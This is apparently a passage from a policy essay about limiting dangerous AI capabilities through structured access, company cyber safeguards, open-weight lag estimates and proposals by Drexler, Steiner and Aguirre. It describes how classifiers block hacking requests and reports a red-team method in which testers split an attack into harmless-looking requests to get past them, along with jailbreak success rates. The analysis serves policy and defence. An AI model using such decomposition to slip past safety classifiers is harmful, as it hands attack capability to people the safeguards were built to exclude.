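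The pressure to expand permissions comes later, when the work requires something developers didn't anticipate. If the literature-review copy stalls twice a week because it can't run a calculation, the quickest fix is to let it run programs. The research then goes faster, and nobody has an obvious reason to revoke the permission.

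## Does restricting access work in practice, and who decides?

If the institute doesn't connect its literature-review copy to the laboratory robot, nobody can start the robot through that copy. The institute could instead leave the robot connected and decide which staff may use it. The leading AI companies now handle some of their most dangerous capabilities this way, keeping the capability in the model and choosing who can use it.

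### Structured access

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) is an early description of an approach in which a developer keeps a model on its own computers and lets people use it through an interface the developer controls. Controls on use set who may use the model and for what. Controls on modification and reproduction stop users from retraining the model or building their own version. The controls on use depend on the others, because approving users achieves little if any of them can copy the model and pass it on.

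A developer that doesn't want people to use its language model for medical diagnosis could remove medical text from the training data. Shevlane points out that it could also vet users and turn away anyone who wants a diagnosis. Laboratories that print DNA to order similarly screen requests for material that could be used in a weapon.

Publishing only part of a system is a poor substitute for controlling access to it. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive replies, so they released the model without the last piece of code needed to generate text. Users either couldn't generate text or found replacement code online and had the whole chatbot. By contrast, OpenAI kept control of GPT-3 and sorted its uses into generally safe ones, such as extracting keywords, forbidden ones, such as spam, and others it judged case by case. OpenAI could watch for violations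 and change the rules later.

### One model under two names

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026. The two models have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Anyone can use Fable 5.1, but only people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted get direct access to Mythos 5.1. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that the company had released the previous version in the same two forms in June.

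Fable 5.1 handles a request about hacking in three steps:

1. A small program called a probe reads the model's internal activity and flags anything related to cybersecurity.
2. A separate language model examines the flagged conversation. Its judgement and the probe's together determine whether to block it.
3. On most interfaces, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the blocked request.

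These classifiers triggered consistently in Anthropic's cyber tests, so Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8 in those tests. With the safeguards off, the same network wrote working exploits for known Firefox flaws in 245 of 250 trials, though the test left out some of the browser's usual defences.

The restriction therefore doesn't come from modular construction. Fable 5.1 still has its full hacking ability, and a user who got past the classifiers could use it. Claude Security is closer to a service in Drexler's sense. It scans a customer's code and suggests repairs for a person to review. All of Anthropic's enterprise customers can use it, although it runs on Mythos 5.1. The model is general, but the product's narrow interface limits what customers can ask for.

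Outside testers found the classifiers hard to defeat. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and sent more than 6,500 requests without getting a complete working exploit from it alone. But in ten sessions its testers divided an attack into harmless-looking requests, such as a repair and a test of that repair. Four of those sessions produced an exploit, because a less capable model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well unaided, in which case Fable 5.1 contributed little. This is still the method that threatens premise 3, because it combines individually acceptable requests into an attack.

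In October, Anthropic expanded its access program for security professionals into three levels. Its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) presents this as a way to give defenders capabilities that its public models mostly block. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malicious software, Red Team Access adds simulated attacks on systems that the customer has permission to test, and Specialized Access covers systems such as power grids. Anthropic tested the safeguards on Claude Opus 5.5 with ten multistage hacking challenges, running each five times, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) gives the results.

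| Access | Trials with a block | Trials completed |
|---|---|---|
| General public | 50 of 50 | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 of 50 | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 of 50 | 34 |

Without any safeguards, the model succeeded 67.6% of the time, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026). A Red Team customer therefore had essentially all of the model's ability in this test. Anthropic still blocks some actions for Red Team customers, including the use of ransomware, but for most others it relies on having chosen honest customers.

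### OpenAI's limits on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI also restricts access to a general model. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the company's Critical level for cybersecurity. At that level, a model with the right tools can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI planned to release Astra widely but to open its advanced cyber capabilities only to a small group of testers at first. Approved defenders would get access next, through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

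Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% in OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help. If each attempt on Astra independently had an 8.5% chance of success, someone who made 20 attempts would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. The real chance should be lower because similar attempts tend to fail together, separate classifiers also check for misuse, and OpenAI applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers risky.

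Daybreak Blue offers general models with adjusted safeguards, while Daybreak Red offers specialised models for more advanced work (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI expands Daybreak with specialist cyber model*). In November, OpenAI added GPT-6 Cyber for a limited number of Red customers. OpenAI claims the model beats Astra on most cyber tasks, even when Astra doesn't refuse (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*).

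OpenAI has made a specialised hacking model that is stronger than its public model, Astra, and that only vetted customers can use. This only partly resembles Drexler's design, because he wanted specialists so that the other components could lack the skill, and Astra can still hack.

### How long a restriction lasts

A company can restrict only the models it controls. Once another developer publishes an open-weight model with the same skill, anyone with enough computing power can run it without classifiers or identity checks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. The UK AI Security Institute puts the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months. If that lag held for Astra, counting from September 2026, an open-weight model with similar cyber skills would appear between January and April 2027.

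Neither estimate shows exactly when the danger will arrive. Epoch AI's figure is for general capability, and the lag in one dangerous skill could be much longer or shorter. Developers may also tune open-weight models to do well on familiar tests, which would make the lag look shorter than it is in practice. The AI Security Institute measures a relevant skill, but completing test tasks is easier than attacking a network that staff are defending, and the result doesn't apply to biology. Very large models are also expensive to run, so not everyone can use one as soon as it is published.

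Both figures also describe the past, and the lag depends on companies continuing to publish their models' weights. In October 2026, China proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its list of restricted exports. *Early Edition* (2026), a news digest from the Australian policy institute ASPI, reports that the rules would cover running restricted technology locally abroad but exempt technology that is already public. If China applied them to new open-weight models, the lag might grow. The restriction could end sooner if someone stole a closed model's weights or a rival company had looser rules.

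Restricting access protects only as long as the developer keeps the weights private. If a skill was left out of the model, it is still missing after somebody downloads the weights, at least until they retrain the model or supply the missing facts.

### Time to prepare

A few months could still be valuable if defenders use them well. Drexler hopes that people will use superintelligent services to build defences before dangerous agents appear. That depends on having such a period, when nobody opposes the work.

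He suggests starting with simulated contests in which some AI systems invent attacks and others design defences. The simulated physics could favour the attackers, so that a defence that still won would have a wide margin of safety. People would then build the winning defences before they needed them, watch for dangerous physical capabilities and stop anyone who began to acquire such capabilities.

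In his view, this would work even against an agent with enormous abilities, because taking over requires an advantage over everyone else. Bostrom calls a capability a "superpower" only if it substantially exceeds what the rest of civilisation can do combined. An agent that is brilliant at hacking has no hacking superpower if equally brilliant services have already secured the computers it is trying to break into.

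Wei Dai asked why there would be an unopposed period. If somebody could connect a few services into an agent, or use them to design one, agents would arrive almost as soon as the services did. Drexler had argued only that services *can* come first, and Wei Dai thought the plan mattered to strategy only if they came first by a significant margin.

Drexler expected a margin because he thought agents, unlike services, would need conceptual breakthroughs. Shah offered some support for this, arguing that the training methods of 2019 produced systems that optimised over limited periods and that nobody knew how to get them to plan over very long ones. Wei Dai replied that nobody knew how to do many of the other things comprehensive services would require either, so he saw no reason to expect long-term planning to come last. He also found little in Drexler's report to show that joining services into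 an agent would be difficult.

Events so far favour Wei Dai on whether agents or services would arrive first. The models that find software flaws for defenders in 2026 are agents, though not the kind Drexler feared, and no equally capable non-agent services came before them. Defenders still had a head start because companies restricted access to the strongest models, giving them to defenders before the public.

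Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave its Mythos models to organisations that protect important software. Those organisations found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Anthropic's own scans found 5,500 more by October. These totals come from the company and a survey of some of its partners, but there is independent evidence that such findings are mostly real. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* cites a joint report by two European Union cyber bodies, ENISA and CERT-EU, on a review of 27 software projects. The software's maintainers assessed 88 of the possible flaws that AI models had found and confirmed 95% of them.

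After a flaw is found, the software's owners still have to fix it, and users have to install the fix. Anthropic's count includes more than 33,000 flaws of critical or high severity. To fix that many in a four-month window, the owners would together have to fix about 275 a day.

Rushing to fix flaws can also disrupt systems. Several US networks failed in November 2026, and officials found no evidence of a cyberattack. One failure, at the National Security Agency, came after fixes for flaws in the programming language PHP that researchers had exploited with the help of AI tools. ASPI's *US officials find no cyberattack behind a week of outages* (2026) relays a report, based on three unnamed sources, that rushed fixes for AI-discovered flaws had temporarily overwhelmed systems.

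Software is also a favourable case for Drexler. A company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, while a vaccine against a new pathogen takes far longer to test, make and deliver. Four to seven months might be enough to secure many important programs but is very little time to build the physical defences he had in mind.

### Misuse by people with access

Defenders need the strongest models, but each organisation that gets one adds another chance of misuse. Suppose a company approves 100 organisations, and at each one there is a 1% chance per year that a dishonest employee or a thief with a stolen password misuses the model. If those chances are independent, there is a 63% chance of at least one case that year. With ten organisations, it would be about 10%.

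Companies vet users and also monitor those they approve. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic generally requires its security customers to let it retain data to look for misuse, and that individual researchers can't get Red Team Access. Johnson reports that OpenAI added stricter identity and account checks for GPT-6 Cyber, and that the model checks in with the company more often when a user asks for something risky.

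These measures work best against crude misuse. A security firm with permission to attack its client's network sends much the same requests as a criminal would, and the model cannot reliably verify that permission. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 does.

Services offer no special protection against this danger, since an obedient service obeys whoever controls it. Wei Dai also worried that if the remaining risk is what people choose to do with services, as Drexler's way of dividing the problem implies, developers might feel free to build any service and leave the consequences to someone else. Shah was more hopeful, and imagined services that would warn people how disruptive a new technology might be or whether a plan closed off future options. Wei Dai doubted that anyone could train such a service, because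 there are few historical examples to learn from and new technologies create situations unlike the old ones.

### The people who grant access

A company that decides who may use the strongest models has power over everyone who needs them. Governments have begun to share that power. On 12 June 2026, the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of national security risks. It partly reversed the order two weeks later. *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations* (The News International, 2026) describes the approved users as "trusted" American organisations. *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (Moon, 2026) reports that Anthropic restored their access only after the government gave permission.

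The US government also helps review each applicant for Anthropic's Specialized Access. Only certain US organisations could use Mythos 5.1 when it came out, according to eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the first testers of the full cyber capabilities of OpenAI's Astra included the US government, and that the company declined to name the organisations in the group. OpenAI has since given cyber models to NATO, ENISA, national agencies in France, Germany and Poland, and a Ukrainian ministry. A hospital in a country outside these alliances also has software to protect, but it has no say in how the US government and these companies decide who gets access.

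Whoever grants access also sets the terms. In the autumn, OpenAI told Daybreak Blue members that it would use data from sessions on personal accounts to improve its models, even if they had opted out of sharing it. Members objected that OpenAI might use their work to compete with them. The company then said they could still keep their data out of training and that it wanted the data to prevent misuse, Johnson reports.

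Shevlane anticipated the objection that structured access centralises power. He replied that governments or independent bodies could set the rules, much as the law forbids shops to sell alcohol to children. He also doubted that publishing a model spreads power evenly, because it lets everyone use the model without giving anyone a say over how others use it. Many technologies mainly help people who are already powerful. Selling handcuffs in every shop would not give citizens the power of arrest, and an employee can't turn a workplace surveillance system on the boss.

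This is a good answer to the claim that open publication is automatically more democratic, but it doesn't make the current arrangements accountable, because the rules he had in mind mostly don't exist yet. ASPI reports that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has proposed letting state officials intervene when they judge that a company's models may go rogue. Anthropic has offered Congress a much narrower draft, which would let the federal government block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The draft would also override some state laws.

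Dividing AI into services wouldn't settle who decides on access. Drexler thought his model was compatible with many independent developers or a few dominant ones, and he noted that private, fast-improving research tools could concentrate capability in a single leading developer.

### Steiner's objection

Charlie Steiner, a writer on AI alignment, argues that a world of safe AI services would be a totalitarian police state, though he prefers that to extinction. Drexler's report sounds like business as usual, but Steiner notes that almost anyone may build an AI today. If a single unsafe agent could upset the whole arrangement, somebody would have to take away that freedom, along with unfiltered use of superintelligent services. As technology improves, catastrophic harm takes less skill, so somebody would have to watch more and more people. Steiner argues that those in power at the start would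 have the best AI and would use it to stay in power.

A commenter asked why this was a complaint about services in particular, since any plan to stop people from building rogue AI has the same implication. Steiner agreed that it wasn't very specific to services. So the objection gives no reason to prefer a single superintelligent agent, which would need at least as much power over people to prevent rivals. But it does count against any claim that services make enforcement unnecessary.

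Drexler's own description partly supports Steiner's view, because it includes continuous surveillance and security measures against hostile actors. He wanted the surveillance to concentrate on physical capabilities, such as equipment that could make weapons, and he expected well-designed defences to allow milder interventions than crude defences would. He called for impartial services but admitted that they raise deep questions about constitutional order, which he didn't try to answer. How oppressive enforcement becomes depends largely on what the enforcers have to monitor. Inspecting a few hundred data centres would be far less intrusive than reading everyone's conversations with an AI.

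### Aguirre's proposal

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) proposes a plan that relies on monitoring hardware. He describes AGI as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. Systems with one or two of these properties can be useful tools that people control, but he thinks the danger lies in combining all three. He would "close the gates" to that combination and develop tools instead. In the cancer programme, his plan would allow a brilliant molecule-design system with no other skills, and perhaps a general assistant that acts only under close supervision. It would rule out the agent that has a budget, the laboratory and several years to work unsupervised.

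Governments would enforce this mainly by regulating computing power. Companies would have to report how much they use, and the law would set hard caps on the amount used to train and run models. Security features in the chips would help enforce those caps. A developer that combined all three properties in one system would be strictly liable, meaning it would pay for any harm even if it had been careful. Makers of more limited systems would get legal protection, and riskier systems would face stricter regulation.

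Aguirre's plan answers several of the earlier objections. Wei Dai saw no reason to expect that people would get time to prepare before agents arrive, and Aguirre would use the law to give them that time. Because only a handful of companies make specialised AI chips, inspectors could track the chips and leave most people alone. Aguirre also worries about a few companies absorbing much of the economy, and he wants public and non-profit development to spread the benefits of tools.

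A cap could become less effective as developers learn to train equally capable models with less computation. Regulators would then have to keep lowering it and inspect more computers, including smaller ones, which raises Steiner's worry again. A company or country that kept to the limits would also need to trust its rivals to do the same, because competition pushes developers towards unified agents. Aguirre accepts that lasting limits require international agreements and that political will is what is missing.

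The proposal has become harder to carry out since he published it in March 2025. At that time, autonomy lagged behind the other two properties, so governments could have stopped before all three were combined. Autonomous general models are now on sale, so enforcing his limit might mean withdrawing products that people already depend on. The limit would also have to cover agents that people assemble from existing parts. A loop that joins a planner to an executor needs no new training run, so a cap on training wouldn't affect it. A cap on running models could slow it down, but a cap low enough to do that might also slow ordinary services.
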